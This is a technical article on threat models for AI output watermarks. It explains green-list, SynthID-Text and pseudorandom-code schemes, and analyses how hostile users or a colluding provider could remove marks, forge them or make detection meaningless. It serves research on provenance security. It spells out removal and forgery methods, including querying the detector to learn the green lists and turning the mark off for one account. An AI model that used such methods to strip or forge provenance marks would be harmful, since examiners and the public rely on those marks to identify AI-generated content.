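# Threat models for AI watermarking, including cooperation between provider and user

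## How watermarks on AI output work, and who has to be trusted

A watermark on AI output is a hidden signal that the operator of a generative model puts into text, images or sound as the model produces them. A detection algorithm with the right secret can later test for the signal and estimate how likely it is that the content came from that model. Software that looks for the stylistic habits of machine prose has no such secret and is less accurate. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarking research, puts such software's error rates at one in a thousand or higher, with no guarantee for unfamiliar kinds of writing.

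Google has watermarked the text of its Gemini assistant since 2024. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way, took effect on 2 August 2026. Within days, Anthropic disclosed that its new Claude models would watermark all their text and that users could not turn the watermark off. Users protested, and the company gave assurances. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) examined both sides' claims and concluded that outsiders could check almost none of them against the deployed system.

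Security research on watermarks mostly examines what a hostile user can do to a watermark applied by an honest provider. A provider who wants the user to succeed, or a single employee with access to the keys, poses a different problem. Understanding why requires knowing what each party does.

### The parties and the life of a mark

| Party | What it does | What it usually holds |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Runs the model and has the job of marking its output | The generation key, and mostly the detection key too |
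| Developer | Trains the model, where another company serves it | The weights, sometimes the keys |
| Deployer | Serves a developer's model to users | The running model and its settings |
| User | Prompts the model and receives the output | The output |
| Detector | Decides whether content carries the mark | The detection key |
| Auditor | Brings content to the detector and relies on the answer | The content |

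For a chatbot on its maker's own website, a threat model needs to include only the provider, the user and the detector. Commercial services often involve more parties. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of AI models sold as cloud services, adds the businesses that build applications on a model and the resellers and gateways that relay traffic to it. Without some extra mechanism, a reseller's customer cannot tell which model is answering. Claude, for example, is available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, and according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the text mark is present on those routes too.

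Watermarking begins when the provider generates a secret key. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) describes the next steps for marks in program code. The provider embeds the mark during generation and the output goes to the user, who may rename variables or restructure the program. Later a university, an employer or a court submits the code to a detection service, which tests it against the key of every registered provider, at about 40 milliseconds per key, and reports a match or none. The paper calls this arrangement "provider-as-verifier" and describes it as standard for watermarks that use a secret key. *PVMark* (2025) also observes that, in earlier work, the party that detects the mark is mostly the party that embedded it, because it owns the key.

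### The green-list watermark, step by step

The best-known text watermark comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The watermark intervenes just before the draw. In the version with a secret key:

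1. The provider feeds the last few tokens, together with the key, into a pseudorandom function, a kind of hash whose results look random to anyone without the key.
2. The result seeds a random split of the whole vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. The provider adds a constant δ to the score of every green token and leaves the red ones alone.
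4. The model draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities, and the procedure starts again with a fresh split.

The effect of this bias depends on how strongly the model already favours one word over another. Suppose "big" and "large" are equally likely, and only "large" is green. With δ = 2, the odds in favour of "large" rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, so the model picks it roughly 88 per cent of the time. A reader has no reason to mind which word appears, but over a few hundred tokens these small shifts produce far more green tokens than chance would.

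Detection needs the key and the text but not the model. The detector recomputes the split at each position, counts the green tokens, G, among the T tokens of the text, and compares the count with what an author ignorant of the lists would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens contains 50 green tokens on average, which puts z near 0. The denominator of z is √37.5, about 6.1, so a text with 90 green tokens scores (90 − 50) / 6.1, or about 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest declaring a text watermarked when z exceeds 4, which at this length requires at least 75 green tokens. An unmarked text exceeds that threshold by chance about three times in 100,000. When they tried γ = 0.25 and δ = 2 on a small open model, with some 500 texts of about 200 tokens each, the test caught 99.4 per cent of the marked texts.

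The statistical test assumes that each token is an independent trial, which isn't true when text repeats. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the full name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one coincidence. Counting each distinct pair only once fixes this.

Gemini and Claude use a relative of this scheme, SynthID-Text. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's ordinary distribution, scores each using the key and the preceding words, and picks one through a knockout tournament that favours higher scores. The detector averages the scores over the text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The game feels the same, but someone who knows pi can recognise the digits afterwards from the list of moves. With some settings, SynthID-Text leaves the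 distribution of any single answer unchanged.

Many image generators start with random noise and turn it into a picture by removing noise over many steps. A provider can watermark the image by using a key to choose starting noise that contains a pattern but still looks random. One way to do this is with a pseudorandom code, whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. To check an image, a detector runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then tests the estimate for the pattern. Because this requires the model, the checker described in *Reject and Report* (2026) needs the owner's model as well as the key. The checker may be the owner or a provenance service that the owner has entrusted with the secrets.

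### Why a fixed answer has no room for a mark

All these methods depend on the model having more than one plausible next token. After "2 + 2 =", a model might give "4" a probability of 99.9 per cent. If "4" is on the red list, a δ of 2 on every other token still leaves "4" at about 99.3 per cent. A provider could force a green token anyway, but the sum would then be wrong.

Zhao and colleagues point out that if a prompt demands one fixed response, the only way to mark the response is to disobey the prompt. For marks that nobody can notice without the key, this limit is proven, so better engineering will not remove it. In practice, marking starts to fail well before the response is fully fixed. In one failure that Kirchenbauer and colleagues print, the model recited a sports report almost word for word, and the passage scored z = −1.13, meaning it had slightly fewer green tokens than expected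 by chance. When Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source SynthID-Text on two open models, detection of marked code stayed near chance.

A watermark can be missing for many innocent reasons. Anthropic's list includes heavy editing, translation, short passages and unsupported platforms, and, for six older Claude models, some non-default sampling settings. A provider that deliberately left the watermark out could cite the same reasons.

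### Four properties

Most claims about watermarks concern four properties. The informal definitions here are enough to follow the arguments, but the formal ones matter for determining which proofs still hold when the provider is dishonest.

The false positive rate is the chance that the detector flags content somebody made independently of the key. Zhao and colleagues require the bound on this rate to hold for any fixed piece of content, with the chance taken over the random choice of key. This is stricter than requiring a low average rate over typical writing, which would still allow a detector to keep flagging the same unusual writer. The rate covers only accidental flags, so bounding it gives no protection against a person who is trying to get a text flagged.

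A watermark is robust to a stated class of edits if the detector still finds it after those edits. The class has to be stated because no mark survives every edit. For example, replacing the whole text with an unrelated one removes any mark. Paraphrasing substantially weakened every text scheme that Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *VOW*, which presents a design for checking texts without showing them to the detection service.

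A watermark is undetectable if no efficient test can tell marked output from unmarked output without the key, however many prompts the tester sends. This is the strongest available guarantee of quality, because any measurable loss of quality would itself serve as a test. But it also means that outsiders without the key cannot tell whether the mark is missing.

Unforgeability means that nobody without the generation key can make content that is attributed to the model. In its strict form, it conflicts with robustness. If someone deletes the word "not" from a sentence in a harmless marked answer, a robust detector still recognises the mark, and the model appears to have given the resulting dangerous advice. Zhao and colleagues avoid this conflict by using two tests on the same output, a tolerant one for detection and an exact one for attribution.

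Undetectability and unforgeability are promises about people who lack the key. The provider has it.

### What trust in the provider covers

In the green-list scheme and most others, the same key is used to add the watermark and to detect it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that anyone who has the detector can therefore produce new content with the original provider's mark. This is why providers are usually reluctant to share detectors. According to *DHMark* (2026), sharing the secret key may help people forge or remove marks, but keeping it behind an online service requires everyone to trust the service and perhaps to show it the text. Schemes built on digital signatures let outsiders check a mark without being able to make one, but a provider still holds the signing key.

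Luan and colleagues use the term "faithful marking" to mean that the provider marks every output it has declared it will mark and uses the key for nothing else. A detection result means nothing unless the provider does both. A provider needs no skill at breaking watermarks to fail at this, since it can let AI text circulate without a mark or use the key to mark text that the model never wrote.

Many designs assume that the provider is trustworthy without saying so. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026), whose scheme gives each user a private key, explicitly assumes a trusted provider, meaning one that does not leak users' keys and communicates over a secure channel. Zhou and colleagues find that most research on AI models also avoids dealing with the boundary between customer and provider by trusting the provider.

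Nemecek and colleagues class key management among the things outsiders cannot verify until audit institutions exist. A provider could give each customer a separate key and identify the source of a text by finding which key matches, and no outside test would distinguish this from using one key for everyone. To check that a provider marks the outputs it promised to mark, Luan and colleagues propose running a sample of them through the detector. This would expose a provider that marks nothing, but it would probably miss one that leaves the mark off for a single favoured account, unless the sample included that account's outputs.

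### Four kinds of cooperation that share one name

The literature uses "collusion" for at least four arrangements, and a defence against one may do nothing about the others.

Some providers may want a watermark that identifies the account as well as the model. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes marks that embed a user ID in everything a person generates. Several users can then combine their outputs to try to prevent the result from being traced to any of them. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) presents a scheme that its authors believe is the first to be secure against "any sort of collusion" among users, assuming the provider is honest.

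In the provider-with-user threat model, the provider or an insider helps a user obtain unmarked output or put the mark on content that the model did not produce. They can help during generation or by handing over the key.

A watermark detection service may have an interest in whether it reports an output as marked. Luan and colleagues do not assume the service is independent of the model's owner, since one company may run both, and they allow the service to deviate from the protocol in any way.

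*Seller with a certifying third party.* This threat model comes from the older trade in digital copies, where a seller marks each copy so that a leak can be traced to its buyer, and a third party helps keep the marking fair. If the seller and the third party conspire, they can frame a buyer who leaked nothing. *A new watermarking protocol against conspiracy* (Zhang, Kou and colleagues, 2006) addresses this "conspiracy problem" with a protocol in which none of the three parties knows the exact watermark.

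The main subject here is cooperation between provider and user, which has little literature of its own. The other three threat models matter because defences against them can sometimes work here too. Cooperation is an awkward case because the provider itself implements the watermark. Users who pool their outputs still have to defeat a watermark that is present in the text, but a user with a friend at the provider may never receive watermarked text at all. In the green-list scheme, the friend could do this just by setting δ to zero for one account.

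## The usual threat model: an honest provider and a hostile user

Most watermark designers plan for a hostile user who has no help from anyone at the provider. Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave an early description of this attacker in an appendix to their 2023 paper on the green-list watermark, and papers from 2025 and 2026 still use most of it.

The appendix describes a model owner who offers a text generator online and an attacker who tries to strip the watermark from the output. The attacker moves second and knows the watermark is there. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had in mind people who run social media bots or hand in a model's essay as their own work. They defined adversarial behaviour only as removing the watermark, and treated the owner as the defender throughout.

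The watermark can run in two modes. In public mode, everyone knows the hashing scheme and its seed, so anyone, including the attacker, can run the detector. In private mode, the attacker knows the algorithm but not the key, and only the owner can run the detector. The owner offers detection as an online service and limits how often people can use it.

Without that limit, an attacker could submit many slight variants of one text and see how the detector's answers change, or could work out the green lists themselves. If each list depends only on the preceding token and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, learning every list means submitting about 2.5 billion tokens to the detector. Kirchenbauer and colleagues thought an attacker could learn at least some of the lists this way. Basing each list on more of the preceding tokens defeats this attack but makes the watermark more fragile, because with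 a window of five tokens, changing one token reshuffles the lists for the next five. They recommended a window of two or three, and suggested that an owner could also pick one of several secret keys at random for each response.

They also had to define a successful attack. Wrecking the text always removes the watermark, so an attack counts only if the text stays good. By their standard, the defence holds if the text left after removing the watermark is no better than what a public model would have written.

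The green-list watermark resists a hostile user fairly well. In a simplified version, half the vocabulary is green at each step and the model never picks a red token. An attacker who knows everything about the watermark and changes 200 tokens out of 1,000 in the most damaging way can create at most 400 red tokens, so z is still about 6.3. For the ordinary version, Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested an attacker without the key who used a smaller language model to replace words in nearly 500 texts. Replacing a tenth of the tokens cut the detection rate from 98.4 to 81.9 per cent. Replacing three tenths cut it to 35.3 per cent, but tripled the texts' average perplexity, a measure of how improbable they are under a language model.

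The detector's score depends on the green lists but not on δ, the strength of the bias, so an owner can vary δ without changing the detector. In the same paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest turning the watermark on, or turning it up, only for accounts that behave suspiciously. This would spare ordinary users, but it also makes a per-account switch a normal part of the system. That switch becomes a concern once the owner is under suspicion, and the threat model does not cover who operates it.

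### What later papers let the attacker have

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues list three things an attacker may want: to remove a mark, to forge one, or to extract the secret key. Extracting the key is much the hardest, but in most cases an attacker who manages it can then remove and forge marks easily. The survey grades attackers by their access:

- **Generator.** Some attackers can request as much marked output as they like under the same key, while others have only a few samples. An attacker may also have the model's weights, or be able to query the model with the watermark off.
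- **Detector.** An attacker may be able to test no texts, a few or as many as they want. A detector that returns a score gives away more than one that answers yes or no.
- **Keys.** An attacker may be able to have text marked under keys of their own choosing, which helps them learn how the mark works.
- **Surrogate models.** Even a weaker model can paraphrase or regenerate marked content.

The attacker's access determines which attacks a designer must consider. *PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by access, then presents a watermark that hides a short message, such as a user's identity, in the text. Some attacks learn the green lists by querying the model at scale, which works only if the watermark biases the same words repeatedly. Some work best with feedback from the detector. Others need neither and instead use open paraphrasing models trained to move text away from the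 watermark.

Guo and colleagues then define two levels of attacker. A TM0 attacker edits a marked text without regard to how the watermark works. A TM1 attacker has the full public specification and can use open-source models, public collections of marked text and a home-made copy of the watermarking system. Neither attacker has the key or gets any feedback from the detector. The paper lists misuse by insiders at organisations that run their own models as one reason for tracing text to a user, but neither level covers an insider who has the key.

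Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, start with a weaker attacker, which they call "no-box". This attacker sees only the text to be cleaned and cannot query the generator or the detector. The schemes tested put the watermark in the meaning of whole sentences rather than the choice of tokens, in the hope that it will survive rewording. An attack succeeds only if the text escapes detection and scores at least 90 per cent for content preservation. With the detector set to flag 5 per cent of human texts, the no-box attack succeeded on 32.6 to 47.9 per cent of documents across four existing schemes. The best no-box attack on their own scheme, k-SwordStamp, succeeded on 10.8 per cent. The 5 per cent false positive rate favours the defender, since a stricter threshold would let more edited texts through.

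The table compares these attackers with the forger in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025).

| | Kirchenbauer and colleagues, private mode | Aremu and colleagues | Guo and colleagues, TM1 | Diaa and colleagues, no-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Removal | Forgery | Making the hidden message unreadable | Removal |
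| Knows the algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if adaptive |
| Marked samples | Output of the service | Unlimited | The text itself and public collections | Only the text itself |
| Detector queries | Limited | None | None | None |
| Other models | Weaker ones | A surrogate or, in a harder test, the provider's own model | Open-source models | Weaker ones |
| Secret key | No | No | No | Only in a stress test |

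The three newer papers give the attacker no access to the detector, whereas the 2023 model allowed limited access. They also assume that the algorithm is public, following Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography that security should depend on the key alone.

### Why the attacker's own model has to be weaker

The 2023 threat model lets the attacker use other language models without watermarks, but only ones weaker than the watermarked model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues explain that someone with an equally strong model would not need the watermarked service. Diaa and colleagues also restrict their attacker to lower-quality generators, because an equally capable one could produce text without a watermark.

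Removal attacks matter only when the watermarked model is better than any unmarked model the user can access. Suppose a student wants an essay with no watermark. If her only unmarked model is weaker, she can hand in its weaker essay, or she can reword the marked model's essay, which loses some quality and may leave enough of the watermark to get her caught. If she has an unmarked model that is just as good, she can use that and has no watermark to remove.

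This restriction is sensible against outsiders, although the quality gap disappears whenever an open model is good enough for the job. A cooperating provider removes the gap completely, because it already has the generator that the threat model rules out, which is the same model with the watermark switched off. By the 2023 standard, the defence has then failed without any editing by the user, whose unwatermarked text is as good as anything the service can produce.

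Zhao and colleagues include access to the unmarked model in their list. They describe using it for comparison, because someone who can see both marked and unmarked output can more easily tell whether a mark is present. But a user who only wants unmarked text doesn't need to compare the two.

Diaa and colleagues' stress test gives the attacker the detector and the secret key, so it comes closer to modelling a dishonest provider. The attacker's success rate rose from 10.8 to 39.7 per cent against k-SwordStamp and reached 65.5 per cent against k-SemStamp, the older scheme on which k-SwordStamp builds. With the largest search budget, the attacker evaded k-SwordStamp's detector on 85.4 per cent of texts, but fewer than half of those kept enough of the content to count as successes. The attacker still had to rewrite marked text using a weaker model. A leaked key therefore helps an attacker much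 less than a provider could by leaving the mark out.

### Forgery by outsiders

A forger wants the text to carry a watermark, so the attack is still useful to someone who has an equally good model without one. Typically, the forger gets an open model to write something vile and adds a provider's watermark so that people blame the provider.

Aremu and colleagues assume a responsible provider that stores its keys securely, controls how its model is deployed and has safety filters that work. The last assumption is necessary because nobody needs to forge a harmful answer that the real model would write on request, though they admit that people can still get round many filters. Their attacker can collect any number of watermarked answers and learn the pattern from them. Against a single-key green-list watermark, attackers with 100 samples succeeded at most 9 per cent of the time. With 10,000 samples,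 the success rate rose to 79 per cent for an attacker with the provider's own model and 63 per cent for one with a weaker substitute.

Their defence leaves the underlying watermark alone and changes how the provider uses its keys:

1. The provider holds r secret keys and draws one at random for each query. It marks the answer with that key only.
2. The detector tests a text against all r keys. It uses a stricter threshold for each one, to keep the overall false positive rate at 1 per cent. With four keys, each test can afford a false positive rate of about 0.25 per cent.
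3. If no key matches, the text is not the provider's. If exactly one matches, the detector accepts the text as genuine. If two or more match, it treats the text as forged.

Someone who learns from a pile of answers marked with different keys learns a mixture of the marks, and text written in that mixture tends to trigger several keys at once. Suppose a forged text triggers each key with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it triggers exactly one is

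r · p · (1 − p)^(r − 1)

With four keys, a forger succeeds at most 42 per cent of the time, when p = 0.25. A forger who imitates the marks well enough to reach p = 0.9 succeeds only 0.4 per cent of the time. The bound does not depend on how many samples the forger has collected, but it does depend on the keys being equally likely to respond and responding independently. Aremu and colleagues warn that hiding which key marked which answer does not guarantee either condition.

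The measured rates count a forgery only if the text is harmful and the detector accepts it:

| Attack | One key | Four keys |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the pattern, four green-list variants | 64–87% | 15–26% |
| Fine-tuning a model on marked text, first set of harmful prompts | 82% | 6% |
| The same, second set of harmful prompts | 74% | 1% |
| Averaging marked images (preliminary, no test for harm) | 100% | 2% |
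| Attacker knows which key marked each training sample | – | up to 65% |
| Attacker sorts the samples by key without being told | – | up to 62% |

The paper's abstract describes a fall from "as high as 87%" to "as low as 1%", but those two figures come from different attacks. The individual rows still show a large improvement, and the drawback is small, since with four keys the detector rejects about 3 per cent of genuine text. Much of the gain comes from requiring text to match exactly one key. In one test with four keys, accepting any match reduced forgery from 75 to 51 per cent, while requiring exactly one match reduced it to 21 per cent.

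The last two rows are less encouraging. Aremu and colleagues first gave the attacker labels showing which key had marked each training sample, and the forgery rate rose to 65 per cent. They then withheld the labels and let the attacker group the samples by their statistics. Grouping worked almost as well as having the labels against Unigram, a variant that uses one fixed green list for all text. Against a variant whose lists depend on the surrounding words, the highest forgery rate at the largest sample size was 45 per cent. The defence also doesn't stop someone from changing a few words in a genuine answer to reverse its meaning.

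This analysis assumes that the keys stay secret and that attackers cannot use the detector. A forger who cannot test texts in advance has to publish them without knowing which will pass. If each has a 30 per cent chance of triggering several keys, ten forgeries have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one that does, and that one casts doubt on the rest. A forger with access to the detector could publish only the texts that pass. However, Aremu and colleagues advise against treating several matches as proof of guilt, since an innocent user who combines parts of different answers can produce the same result.

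An employee of the provider could undo most of this protection without leaking a key, by leaking a record of which key marked which answer. That information raised forgery to 65 per cent. Leaking a key would make forgery easy, because the detector accepts text marked with a single key as genuine.

### Removal without anyone's help

A determined user may not need the provider's help to remove a mark. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without significantly damaging the quality of the output. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has two tools:

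- **A quality oracle** judges how good a candidate answer is as a response to the prompt. It only has to be reliable up to the quality of the marked model's own answers.
- **A perturbation oracle** makes random changes to an answer. Each change must have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality at least as high, and a long series of changes must be able to reach answers all over the space of good ones, without getting stuck near the starting point.

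Given both, the theorem guarantees an efficient attack that turns a marked answer into one that is very probably unmarked and no worse. If the false positive rate is low, meaning the detector rarely flags text that people wrote independently, marked answers can make up only a small share of all the good answers to a prompt. An attacker who keeps making small changes, and rejects any that lower the quality, therefore drifts towards a more or less random good answer, which is almost certainly unmarked.

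The proof covers watermarks with a secret key, and the attacker does not have to know which scheme the provider uses. The attacker's model can also be weaker than the marked one, since a model that could not have written an essay may still be able to judge it and suggest small edits. Zhang and colleagues expect attackers to gain a further advantage as models improve, partly because better models are better judges.

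The theorem guarantees equal quality but not the same meaning, so the attacker may get a different essay that would earn the same grade. That is enough for a student with an assignment, but not for someone who needs to keep the content of a particular watermarked document. Diaa and colleagues measure a harder task because they impose a 90 per cent content requirement.

As a demonstration, Zhang and colleagues attacked three text watermarks on Llama 2, a small open model. The average z-score of the green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, below the detection threshold of 4. The score of a fixed-list variant fell from 8.2 to 1.5, and that of a different type of scheme fell from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4 compared the attacked texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference, and the averages were between −0.07 and −0.09. These averages cover only successful attacks and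 rely on a language model's judgment.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) tests such attacks with stricter quality control. The attacker again accepted an edit only if an automatic judge approved it. Human annotators then reviewed up to 20 successful attacks for each combination of watermark and editing method, and the researchers multiplied the success rate by the share of texts that the annotators found at least as good as the original. Against one watermark, Adaptive, word-by-word editing lowered the average detection score from 99.3 to 70.4 but never removed the mark. This result is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the attacker has both oracles. It shows that real tools can fall short of those oracles, so a user working alone may put in a lot of effort and still fail.

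Zhang and colleagues still see uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping AI text out of training data and making cheating less convenient. They say such a watermark should at least catch text that someone copied and pasted unchanged. Even this requirement assumes that the provider watermarked the text.

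## What happens to the security proofs when the provider helps the user

Some watermarks have security proofs that state their assumptions, so we can find the exact step that relies on the provider's honesty and see how much of the proof holds without it. Two designs by overlapping teams are well suited to this analysis: a 2023 text watermark that nobody can notice without the key, and a kind of error-correcting code from 2024 that makes such watermarks much harder to damage.

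### Hiding a mark in the model's random choices

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) treats text as a string of bits. GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, for example, needs about 17 bits per token. At each position, the model supplies a probability p that the next bit is 1. An ordinary model draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and writes a 1 if u is at most p. The watermarked model follows the same rule but computes u from a secret key, using a pseudorandom function. To a user without the key, each bit still seems to be 1 with probability p.

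The detector recomputes each u and scores the bit: ln(1/u) for a 1, and ln(1/(1 − u)) for a 0. If the text has nothing to do with the key, the scores average 1 per bit. In marked text they average

1 + ln 2 · H

where H is the entropy of the bit, a measure of how open the model's choice was. H is 1 for a fair coin flip and 0 for a bit that could only have come out one way. An unmarked text of 2,500 bits scores about 2,500, give or take 50. A marked text of the same length, with half a bit of entropy per position, scores about 3,370. If the model had no choice at any position, the marked text also scores about 2,500 and the detector finds nothing.

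Using the same values of u for every answer would make the answers resemble each other, and users would eventually notice. The model therefore begins each answer with unmarked text, and continues until this opening is random enough that it will practically never be repeated. It then computes the remaining values of u from the opening and the key. The resulting mark is undetectable but fragile, because changing one token of the opening changes every value computed from it.

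### Pseudorandom codes

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) dealt with this fragility. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some bits have flipped. Normally, anyone can see the pattern this redundancy creates. In a pseudorandom code, only someone with the detection key can tell a codeword from random bits.

1. To generate the keys, the provider draws a secret list of parity checks. Each check names a few positions in a long bit string, and a string passes if it has an even number of 1s in those positions. The provider then computes a generator matrix, which is a recipe for making strings that pass every check.
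2. To encode, the provider uses the matrix to make one of these strings at random, flips some of its bits, and combines the result with a fixed random mask.
3. To decode, the detector takes off the mask and counts the failed checks.

A string unrelated to the key fails about half the checks. With 10,000 checks, it fails 5,000, give or take 50. Under Christ and Gunn's rule, the detector reports a mark if fewer than 4,000 checks fail, which practically never happens by chance.

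The flipped bits in step 2 hide the pattern. Christ and Gunn rely on an established assumption called Learning Parity with Noise, which holds that noisy strings of this kind look random even to someone who has the matrix. They let the number of positions each check covers grow with the logarithm of the string's length, because an attacker could find a check that covers too few positions by trying every combination, while slight damage to the codeword would make most checks useless if they covered too many. Specialised assumptions seem hard to avoid, since *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (2025) rules out constructing codes that tolerate a constant rate of errors from a range of general-purpose cryptographic tools used as black boxes.

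The detection key is the set of parity checks, and the generation key is the matrix. Christ and Gunn prove that, under their assumptions, the provider could publish the matrix without making codewords recognisable. *Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes from Distorted McEliece Assumptions* (Dyseryn, Francati and Venturi, 2026) constructs codes that separate the keys in the same way under different assumptions.

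To mark text, the provider lets the codeword guide the model's random choices. Suppose the next bit has a 30 per cent chance of being a 1. If the codeword has a 1 at that position, the marked model writes a 1 60 per cent of the time. If the codeword has a 0, the model always writes a 0. Codeword bits look like fair coin flips, so the overall chance of a 1 stays at 30 per cent, but the text agrees with the codeword at 80 per cent of such positions.

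Cloudflare's *An early look at cryptographic watermarks for AI-generated content* (2025) describes the equivalent for Stable Diffusion, an image model. The model starts from noise made up of 16,384 random numbers, each as likely to be negative as positive. The provider keeps their sizes but sets their signs from the codeword, positive for a 1 and negative for a 0. To check an image, the detector runs the model backwards without the prompt and reads the signs.

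This recovers the signs only approximately. In a test on 1,000 prompts with unmarked images, Cloudflare recovered 82 per cent of the signs on average, and at least 75 per cent in nine cases out of ten. About 18 per cent of a codeword's bits would therefore be wrong before anyone had edited the image. When Cloudflare chose settings that plausibly kept the code pseudorandom, the parity-check code tolerated at most 5 per cent of bits flipped, and an alternative code built from a pseudorandom function tolerated at most 1 per cent. The parity-check code could tolerate 33 per cent, but only with checks so sparse that the mark no longer counted as cryptographically undetectable. With this way of running the model backwards, the detector would often miss an undetectable mark even in an unedited image. According to Cloudflare, *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* achieved better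 results with a method that needs more computation.

### How much damage a codeword can survive

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a watermark consists of bits, no detector can reliably find it after an attacker has changed more than half of them, unless the detector also flags unrelated content. For an alphabet of q symbols, the limit is a fraction 1 − 1/q. An attacker who replaces every bit with a coin flip changes about half of them and leaves no trace of the codeword, so a detector that still reported a mark would also report one for random strings. Even a detector that wrongly flagged half of all random strings would miss about half the damaged codewords. Francati and colleagues also give simple codes that work below the limit.

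Ordinary use can reach this limit. A routine edit to images marked with the scheme from *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* left the pictures looking intact but flipped about half the recovered signs, and the detector consistently failed to find the mark.

Low entropy is a further problem for watermarking text. Earlier schemes that were both undetectable and robust mostly needed many tokens whose entropy grows with the size of the vocabulary. Mazor, Morgan and Pass, in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026), reduce this to one bit, the entropy of a choice between two equally likely words, in a constant fraction of the tokens. Their mark survives random replacement of just under half the tokens, assuming a strong form of Learning Parity with Noise.

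### Where the definitions assume an honest provider

Zhao and colleagues write the formal definitions in a common notation, where M is the model without a watermark. The marking algorithm, Watermark, uses M and a generation key gk to answer a prompt π. The detection algorithm, Detect, uses a detection key dtk.

A detector has a false positive rate of at most ε if, for every fixed piece of content x,

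Pr over dtk [ Detect(dtk, x) = true ] ≤ ε

The probability comes from the random choice of key, so it holds only if the provider draws the key honestly and x does not depend on the key. A provider with a particular text in mind could instead try many keys and keep one that makes the detector flag that text. If the detector's false positive rate is 0.00001, a provider who tries 100,000 independent keys would find at least one such key about 63 per cent of the time. This would not contradict the stated rate, which covers only keys chosen without looking at the text.

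Undetectability takes the form of a game. An algorithm D can send any prompts it likes to two black boxes, which cryptographers call oracles. One is always the unmarked model. The other is either the unmarked model again or the marked one, and D has to work out which. The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient D,

| Pr[ D with M and M outputs 1 ] − Pr over gk [ D with M and Watermark outputs 1 ] | ≤ negl(λ)

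λ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the keys, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks toward zero very quickly as λ grows. The provider is only an oracle in this game, and it always follows the rules. D can query the oracle but cannot get the key from it or make it skip the mark on an answer. D can also use the unmarked model, but getting unmarked text does not count as a win, because D wins only by telling the boxes apart.

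For robustness, a channel E stands for whatever edits the attacker makes. A detector is robust to E, with error ε, if

x ← Watermark(gk, π)
Pr [ Detect(dtk, E(x)) = false and P(M, π, x) = true ] ≤ ε

The condition P usually means that the answer contained enough entropy to hold a mark. The first line relies on the provider's honesty, since x comes from the marking algorithm. The attacker can act only after that.

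The proofs also restrict what the attacker knows. Christ and Gunn's robustness theorem covers only errors that do not depend on the key. Even this proof needed correcting, because an earlier version overlooked that errors in one part of a long answer could depend on codewords in the previous parts. They fixed it by masking each codeword separately. In *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024) observed that no existing construction was robust to errors that depend on codewords the attacker has already seen, and took up that stronger requirement. An insider who has the key knows much more than an attacker who has seen some codewords.

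### Removal by leaving the mark out

Suppose the provider answers a user's prompt with M instead of Watermark. What the detector does next follows directly from the definition of the false positive rate. M uses neither key, so its answer x is independent of dtk. For each answer that M might give, the detector flags it with probability at most ε, so the average over all possible answers is also at most ε:

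Pr[ Detect(dtk, x) = true ] = Σ Pr[ M(π) = x ] · Pr over dtk [ Detect(dtk, x) = true ] ≤ ε

Christ and colleagues use this averaging step in a different proof, which shows that no useful watermark can stay undetectable to an attacker with unlimited computing time. The bound requires the prompt to be independent of the key. For example, if the user pastes in marked text and the model repeats it, the output may carry the old mark.

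With ε = 0.00001, the detector flags the unmarked answer with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. If a user obtains 1,000 essays this way, the chance that the detector flags any of them is at most 1 per cent, and the same bound applies to 1,000 essays that people wrote themselves. A negative result therefore gives an examiner almost no evidence against collusion, because the detector does not flag at least 99.999 per cent of either kind of essay.

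Lowering the false positive rate protects colluding users as well as innocent writers. Both groups' text is independent of the watermarking key, so the detector cannot tell the two groups apart. At a rate of one in a billion, the detector is as unlikely to flag a colluding user's text as an innocent writer's.

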